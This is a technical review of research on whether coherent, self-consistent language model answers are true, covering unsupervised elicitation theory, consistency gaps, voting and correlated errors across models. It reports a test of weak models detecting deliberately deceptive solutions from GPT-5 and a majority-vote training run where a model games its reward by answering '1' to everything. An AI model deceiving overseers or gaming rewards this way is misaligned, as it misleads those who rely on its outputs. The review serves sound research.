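If L* is 100, the guaranteed accuracy is 36% with 1,000 labels and 80% with 10,000. With a better pretrained model, the true answers take fewer bits to describe, which raises the guaranteed accuracy.

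The guarantee is very loose. Suppose a model gives each true answer a probability of 90%, given the earlier ones. Each answer then takes 0.15 bits to encode, and for a long list the formula guarantees nothing until the number of labels reaches about 60% of the number of questions. Guaranteeing even 50% accuracy would take more labels than questions.

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, says which model is best for measuring description length. Write P for the probabilities that this model, the "prior", gives to sets of answers, and Q for any other distribution over those sets. If δ is small enough, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen set's accuracy is at least:

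E_Q[accuracy] − √(2 log₂(1/δ) ÷ N) − √((2 + o(1)) ÷ (N log₂(1/δ))) × (H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P))

The first term is the average accuracy of sets drawn from Q, and the second is a penalty for having few labels. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out Q is, and o(1) is a correction that becomes negligible. The printed theorem gives the entropy the opposite sign, but its proof supports the sign used here. The best prior is the same either way.

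If Q is the source of the true answers, only the KL divergence depends on the prior, so the prior closest to Q gives the best guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has trained on the largest and most representative sample available. This step is weaker than the theorem, because the theorem concerns the source of *correct* answers and pretraining text also contains popular errors.

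Qiu and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the theorem. It shows that a certain prior maximizes a lower bound on accuracy, but the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate. One could subtract a positive quantity from any valid lower bound and call the method that maximizes the result optimal. The theorem also concerns worst cases, and the best method in those may be less accurate than others in typical cases. Qiu and colleagues haven't compared their method with other ways of penalizing complexity.

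The condition on δ is also strict, since log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the typical description length. If descriptions take 100 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, the penalty for having few labels leaves no guarantee unless there are more than 2,000 labels.

### The conjecture that connects this to training without labels

ICM and similar methods maximize coherence without checking any labels, so these theorems don't cover them directly. Qiu and colleagues try to close the gap by arguing that a trained model already carries the influence of its training examples. Write B for the answers it trained on and A for its answers to new questions. The chain rule gives:

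log₂ P(A | B) + log₂ P(B) = log₂ P(A) + log₂ P(B | A)

Since B is fixed, choosing the most probable A given B also maximizes the right-hand side. That means choosing new answers that are simple in themselves and make the old ones predictable. This resembles maximizing accuracy on labels minus a penalty for complexity.

The two procedures are similar, but Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that they are equivalent (Conjecture 5.9). The conjecture is that they agree for large samples if the number of new questions is right, and that the right number grows in proportion to the number of labelled examples. The argument for it assumes that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors, and that averages per question converge as the number of questions grows. Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption. They also warn that too many new questions can outweigh the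 influence of the training examples. Their proven guarantees therefore apply to methods that use labels, but the methods that prompted the theory mostly don't use them.

### Experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a weak model could detect deception by a much stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult applied maths problems and, when asked, "incorrect but convincing" ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored groups of about five solutions on related topics. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the model scored each one separately by its log-probability, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately.

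That second score is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio, whereas the theory recommends maximizing the joint log-probability. The joint log-probability is the sum of the two scores, so whether it would favor the honest solutions depends on which difference is larger. Shogenji's ratio is a sensible choice because, in Olsson's case of two agreeing witnesses, it was a better guide to whether the witnesses were reliable than to whether their claim was true. But scoring solutions by their log-probability is a weak alternative, since people who use a model as a judge normally ask it for a verdict. The authors also say it is unclear whether the method would work on deception that nobody requested.

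They go further and claim that making answers plausible together across many contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't support that, because the deceptive solutions only had to be convincing one at a time, and GPT-5 wasn't trying to make them fit together.

In another experiment, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of 40 rounds, it kept a randomly chosen share of its answers as examples in the prompt and answered the other questions again. Qiu and colleagues ran this 100 times for each size of share, and later repeated the experiment with 200 questions that never appeared among the examples.

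| Share of answers kept | First experiment, start to end | First experiment, each run's best round | Repeat, same kind of questions, start to end | Repeat, held-out questions, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% to 35.6% | 45.9% | 23.3% to 44.9% | 30.5% to 38.1% |
| 45% | 24.9% to 33.6% | 41.6% | 23.3% to 45.1% | 30.8% to 40.2% |
| 65% | 24.9% to 31.9% | 38.4% | 23.3% to 42.5% | 30.4% to 39.7% |
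| 85% | 24.9% to 27.7% | 34.6% | 23.3% to 40.4% | 30.5% to 40.0% |

The gain of 8 to 10 points on held-out questions is the best evidence that the search does more than make the model's answers consistent with its own examples. The 45.9% is less informative because it averages the best round of each run, which nobody could pick without knowing the right answers. Qiu and colleagues describe the repeat experiment as having the same setup as the first, but it ended 9 to 13 points higher on the same kind of questions, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

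Meta, the model's developer, reports a score of 44.4% on GSM8K. Prompts and scoring differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the search may mostly have recovered ability that the starting prompt failed to bring out. This would fit a rival theory by Huang, Block and colleagues in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). They call the process "sharpening" and start from the observation that self-improvement can't create information the model lacks.

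The version that worked also differed from the one in the theorem. When the model relied only on its current answers as examples, results varied much more between runs, and some runs ended up with only a narrow range of answers. Qiu and colleagues fixed this by generating half the new answers from the original prompt instead. They suspect that without the original prompt, the search had been drifting towards answers that were highly coherent but often wrong.

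In another experiment that showed such drift, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A shared style makes answers easier to predict from one another, but it doesn't make any of them truer. The authors say they picked this case partly because the effect was so clear.

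Qiu and colleagues also compared priors. They took eight models' answers to open-ended research questions and checked whether the models with more coherent answers also ranked higher on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. As priors for measuring coherence, they used pretrained models of various sizes and versions with further training for chat or reasoning. As the priors grew larger, agreement between the coherence and LMArena rankings improved most for the purely pretrained models and least for the chat versions. This is consistent with the theory that pretrained models make better priors, but eight models is a small sample, and LMArena votes measure which replies users prefer rather than which are true.

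### Whether a good prior can replace reliable witnesses

In this theory, the prior plays a role similar to that of partially reliable sources in the witness proofs. A model that gave every set of answers the same probability would be like a worthless witness, because no set would be more coherent than any other.

A prior has to meet a different standard from witnesses, who need only be slightly reliable if enough of them agree independently. Qiu and colleagues say that the true answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior, though each answer needn't be the most likely one on its own. But the true set must be more coherent than every other set. Suppose a model gives the true set a probability of 5%, a popular myth 10%, and 850 other sets 0.1% each. The true set takes 4.3 bits to encode and the average set 9.0, so it meets Qiu and colleagues' condition, but the most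 coherent set is the myth.

More questions don't necessarily help either. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to a true account of some subject and 60% to a myth, and each account determines the answer to every question. Asking the model a thousand questions doesn't change those probabilities, whereas a thousand independent witnesses would add a lot of evidence. Searching harder favors the myth even more, and with β at 10, the search spends 98% of its time on it.

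Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining text and so score badly, and that models with stronger reasoning will find hidden contradictions in the rest. This reply may hold for an isolated conspiracy theory, but it is less convincing for popular errors.

In the witness proofs, independence makes it unlikely that liars will tell the same story. Similarly, errors in the training text shouldn't fit together. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to all the wrong solutions his program could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that merely copied the frequencies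 in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed one false rule consistently, the share was 49%. The pattern was the same in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, where the share was 55 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent false rule. In one exception, the correct solution had a 56% share against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem.

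Krestnikov expected models to favor the truth because it compresses better than error. To test this, he made the false rule longer, so that a model had to store up to 64 constants instead of one. The models didn't prefer the correct solution more often, so compression is still unproven as an explanation even for the preference he did find. In another test, he made solutions that followed a consistent false rule more common than correct ones. The model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons when wrong solutions made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when they made up 80%. These models only learned to predict text and didn't search for coherent answers, but a search that used them as its prior would start with no preference between the truth and an equally common, consistent falsehood, and would start out favoring the falsehood if it was more common.

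## Measurements of existing models: are consistent answers right, and are errors independent?

Researchers can test how far the proofs apply to existing models. They can compare a model's answers with one another and with the truth to see whether inconsistent answers are wrong more often. They can also count how often separate answers contain the same mistake to see whether the errors are independent, as the proofs about witnesses require.

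### Gaps between a model's own probabilities

LawZero, an AI safety group, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities without acting in the world, and proposes training it to keep its probabilities consistent. Potash tested whether current models already do this by comparing the probability each model gave directly with the one calculated from its other estimates using the law of total probability.

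In some items, news sources reported on a claim, and the model had to estimate from a source's track record how likely that source was to be careful. Other items were about faulty machines, batteries, and claims about invented people and companies. Some items stated every number the model needed, while others used only words such as "usually". A program generated the items from known probabilities, so Potash could also measure how far each answer was from the truth.

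Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The gaps and errors below are in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. A large gap is one above 0.5.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation of gap with error | Large gaps, out of 130 | Error of direct answer when gap is large | Error of calculated answer when gap is large |
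|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

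The persistent gap is the gap that remains after accounting for changes in wording. It can exceed the average gap because it weights large gaps more heavily and is calculated from fewer questions.

In these models, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when it was further from the calculated answer. Its average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this relation is expected because two answers that disagree can't both be right. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37, not far below the lowest measured value of 0.40. But a model's two answers share some of their error, which would lower the expected correlation, so questions with large gaps are probably also harder.

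A large gap between a model's direct and calculated answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. When the gap was large, Gemini's calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were usually closer. GLM's two answers were about equally wrong, Grok's direct answer was only slightly worse than its calculated one, and GPT and Opus had too few large gaps to tell. Over all 130 comparisons, the calculated answer was closer to the truth only 39 to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the calculated one would make each model's answers consistent, but it would reduce the average error in only three of the seven models, and by at most 0.07.

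Sometimes the calculated answer is clearly the one to keep. In one item, technicians charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and used slow charging more often for one production line. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly regardless of its line. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. The correct answer is 60.5%, and DeepSeek gave exactly the right numbers for calculating it when asked for them separately.

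The gaps were small for the simpler kinds of items when every number was stated, averaging at most 0.055 for any model. They were largest for claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, where Haiku averaged 0.80 and Gemini 0.64. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200. A model's answers to the same question were also no more consistent when different wordings led it to reason for longer.

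### Consistency checks on forecasts

We can't score a forecast about 2028 until then, but we can already check whether it contradicts the same model's other forecasts. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often failed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. They gave the pair 0.5 and 0.6 the same score as 0.89 and 0.01, because both totals are off by 0.1.

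Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced this with a measure based on arbitrage, which means trading for a guaranteed profit. They treat the forecasts as prices in a market that pays traders according to the logarithmic score, and calculate the most that a trader could be sure of making. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation q, the profit is:

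−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader secures a profit of about 0.010 by moving them to 0.45 and 0.55. When they are 0.89 and 0.01, the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. The prices the trader moves to are the repaired forecast under the logarithmic score, and the profit is the improvement in that score that the repair theorem guarantees.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles. One check used pairs of questions about an event and its negation. On 58% of the pairs from prediction platforms, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 by betting against the forecasts of OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The table shows how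 strongly each forecaster's inconsistency correlated with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| For comparison: errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

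Inconsistent forecasters were usually less accurate, but the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. Another statistical measure of inconsistency predicted it better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Much of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The check on conditional probabilities looks more informative, but it is the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were somewhat less accurate. Paleka and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

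These correlations compare forecasters, so they can help someone choose one, whereas Potash's compare answers from the same model and so can help someone decide which answers to check.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, and asks GPT-4o mini for forecasts on all of them. It then adjusts the forecasts to make them more consistent with each other and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. It became more consistent on the checks used to make the adjustments, but its accuracy and its results on other checks didn't reliably improve.

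This result is compatible with the repair theorem, which guarantees a better total score across the related forecasts. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of those forecasts, and that one can get worse if the model is less accurate on the questions it generated. The repair also doesn't guarantee that later answers will be consistent. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question, repairing each of the first two forecasts against the next one gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

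### Majority voting and the jury theorem

A simpler way to use consistency is to ask a model the same question many times and take its most frequent answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers to each question, each with its own written reasoning, and chose the most common. This method, self-consistency decoding, was more accurate on arithmetic than a single answer for all four models they tested. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Some developers now also use the majority answer as a training reward.

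People often justify voting with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

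The jury theorem uses the same multiplication as the proofs about agreeing witnesses, except that votes against an answer count too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote is eight to six, the chance falls to 84.5%. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3 and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so the chance depends only on the margin, which is two votes here.

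When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. If a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer can still win if the wrong answers are scattered enough that none is as common. Lewis reasoned the same way about liars, who rarely agree on a story because there are so many false ones they could tell.

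### Where voting stops helping

If someone samples a model often enough, the share of samples with each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) derives that the vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer. If a model answers 42 with probability 70% and 105 with probability 30%, a vote over a hundred samples will almost certainly pick 42, whether or not 42 is right.

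Suppose every question has one right answer and one common wrong answer. Each sample is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 30%. For any given question, the samples are independent.

| Samples per question | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 69% |
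| 9 | 98% | 10% | 72% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 3% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

With enough votes, the model's most common answer to each question is almost certain to win, whether it is right or wrong. Overall accuracy peaks at nearly 72%, then falls back to 70% and stays there, because the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this pattern in real models, where more votes helped on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that with other mixtures of questions, accuracy can switch between rising and falling infinitely many times as votes are added.

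Agreement is still informative in this example, but much less so than agreement among independent witnesses. If nine out of nine samples give the same answer, that answer has an 89% chance of being right. If the samples were independent and each were right 65% of the time, the chance would be 99.6%. The samples don't meet the independence condition in the witness proofs, because someone who doesn't know whether a question is easy or hard can infer from one wrong answer that the next is probably wrong too.

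*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) measured how accurate real models can become through voting, using at least 80 answers to each question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, unlimited voting raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 64% to 83% and that of Qwen3-30B from 86% to 90%. Across six models also tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, voting improved accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on AIME but only 4.5 on GPQA. One likely reason is that an AIME answer can be any whole number up to 999, so wrong answers scatter, whereas a GPQA question has only three wrong options.

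### Mistakes that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families on two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many, or slightly more, that were the same every time. So as models get larger, asking the same question again reveals a smaller share of their errors.

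Tan and colleagues also tested a popular method for detecting errors, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. The score was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This gap is partly built in, because they chose the repeated errors for their lack of variation. Even so, a user asking such questions would see wrong answers that look at least as stable as the right ones.

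A much larger experiment shows that repeating a question can add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered each question hundreds of times. Numerical estimates should suit averaging, because one that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

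Within a single question, the samples did behave independently. Their deviations from the model's own average had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But that average was usually wrong, and every sample shared its error. Measured against the truth across all questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

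N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Thirty samples from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty samples reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with using a single sample. If the samples had been independent with no shared error, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also had each sampled estimate revised over three rounds, with the other samples' estimates shown. This reduced the spread of the estimates by 93%, but the error was still only about 2% lower than that of a single answer. Revising the estimates without showing the others improved them at least as much.

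### Mistakes that different models share

Different models might make more independent errors, since different companies train them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they found the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

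| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong options were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, so consulting both would have been little better than consulting one. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

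These rates alone don't determine how likely an answer is to be right when two models agree on it, because that also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 20% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right 83% of the time.

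Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often even if they err independently. It compares how much two models agree with how much independent models of the same accuracy would:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for how accurate those models were.

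Later measurements also found that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Forecasting errors can be correlated without shared mistakes, because two perfectly informed forecasters would give the same probabilities and so have identical errors. But chance events also affect human forecasters' errors, which are much less correlated.

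Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. This criterion is much stricter, because the second model has to be wrong in the same way in all its samples, whereas Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no answer options, which leaves more ways to be wrong. They used the difference between models to detect errors. A small classifier was better at finding repeated errors when it could read the internal activity of a second model as well as the first, so a different model can supply information that more samples from the first can't.

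Some shared errors come from the questions. A badly worded question or an unusually plausible wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option was, and subtracted that effect. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This correction helps to explain why models fail together, but the uncorrected figures are the right ones for judging how much evidence their agreement provides, because an option that misleads every model violates conditional independence whatever the reason.

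### How much a panel of models adds

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the most direct measurement of what a panel adds. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human readers as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

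The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would imply 99.99%. All nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 1,000 items. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the shortfall also appeared on other tasks.

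The best of Kohli's nine models scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But someone without the correct answers can't tell which model is best. A model picked at random from Kohli's nine would score 67.5% on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

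Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared error to the votes of 28 language models. In that model, even very large committees keep making some mistakes. The established methods of combining votes that Kohli tried didn't help much either. They closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when they could use the correct answers.

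Combining models that make different mistakes can help, but models from different developers may still make similar ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Komiyama and colleagues used problems with known answers to weight each model's votes. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B could reach 90.0% by itself and Nemotron-Nano-9B only 73.0%, but together they reached 93.3%, one more problem out of 30 than GPT-OSS-20B alone. When the researchers set the weights on the 2024 problems and tested them on the 2025 problems, 106 of 165 combinations did at least as well as their best member. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of those models, but no mixture beat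 the most accurate model.

Too little disagreement among models can be a warning sign even when the correct answers aren't known. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split, with at least two on each side, on 61% of questions. If twenty models with about that accuracy split much less often, and the questions aren't just easy, the models probably share errors. Their near-unanimity is then weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that long agreement among the robbery witnesses pointed to copying.

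## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Some developers take a vote over a model's answers and then train the model to give the winning answer more often. They take the next vote over the trained model's answers, so a mistake in an early vote can carry over into later ones.

### How a majority-vote reward works

The training program repeats four steps for each batch of questions:

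1. The model answers each question many times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program reads off the final answers to a question and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Each response to that question gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

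Suppose the right answer to a question is 60, and the model answers 42 four times, 60 twice, and 36 and 12 once each. The label is 42, and the average reward is 0.5. Training makes the four responses ending in 42 more probable and the other four less probable, including the two that were right. If all eight responses had ended in 42, every reward would have equaled the average, and the question would have had no effect on the model.

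In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses this reward to train a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. They took each vote over 64 responses and trained on 32 of them. The table shows how often a single response was right before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
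| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% to 15.8% | 28.6% to 48.9% | 32.7% to 73.0% | 24.9% to 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 32.6% to 59.3% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |

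AMC and MATH-500 are also sets of competition maths problems. Accuracy rose a lot on these and on AIME, but only a little on the GPQA science questions, where voting without training had also helped only a little. After training, a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than a vote over 64 responses from the original model. On MATH-500, the trained model did almost as well as a copy trained on the right answers to the test. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers it had voted for.

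Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 33% of the second-hardest group. A model that does worse on easier problems than on harder ones is probably losing marks for other reasons, such as running out of space or not putting its answer where the program reads it. Majority votes can correct this without the right answers, because a response with no readable answer never wins. After training, the model solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them were 73% shorter. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from 22% to 39%.

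Zuo and colleagues also ask how training could work on AIME, where the initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions. They explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still right. When the voted label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, but if the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the label and correctly get 0. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 13% of the model's responses were right to begin with. A rule that gave every response 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing.

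### From improvement to collapse

Zuo and colleagues trained on at most 500 questions at a time. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used essentially the same reward on larger sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), with 32 responses to each of 16 questions per step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 old AIME problems, and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With either training set, it matched the accuracy of a copy trained on the right answers. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as the original model.

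The result was different on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy rose just as fast at first and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that the copy trained with the right answers eventually reached. Then it collapsed, while the copy kept improving. As accuracy fell, the model's reward suddenly jumped, and its output moved sharply away from the original model's. By step 1,200, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

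This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because if all 32 responses end in 1, 1 is the majority answer and every response matches it. A model that solved every problem would earn the same reward, but always answering 1 is much easier to learn. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse on MATH after more than two passes through the problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

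Results were worse for other models and subjects. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions in maths or science. With majority-vote rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on maths, made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

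Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its standard instruction-tuned version learned nothing useful from majority votes. The base version did learn from them after training on worked solutions that showed the reasoning, and it learned much more if it had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of maths text. Training on final solutions without the reasoning didn't help. This supports Qiu and colleagues' view that the useful signal comes from what the model has already learned.

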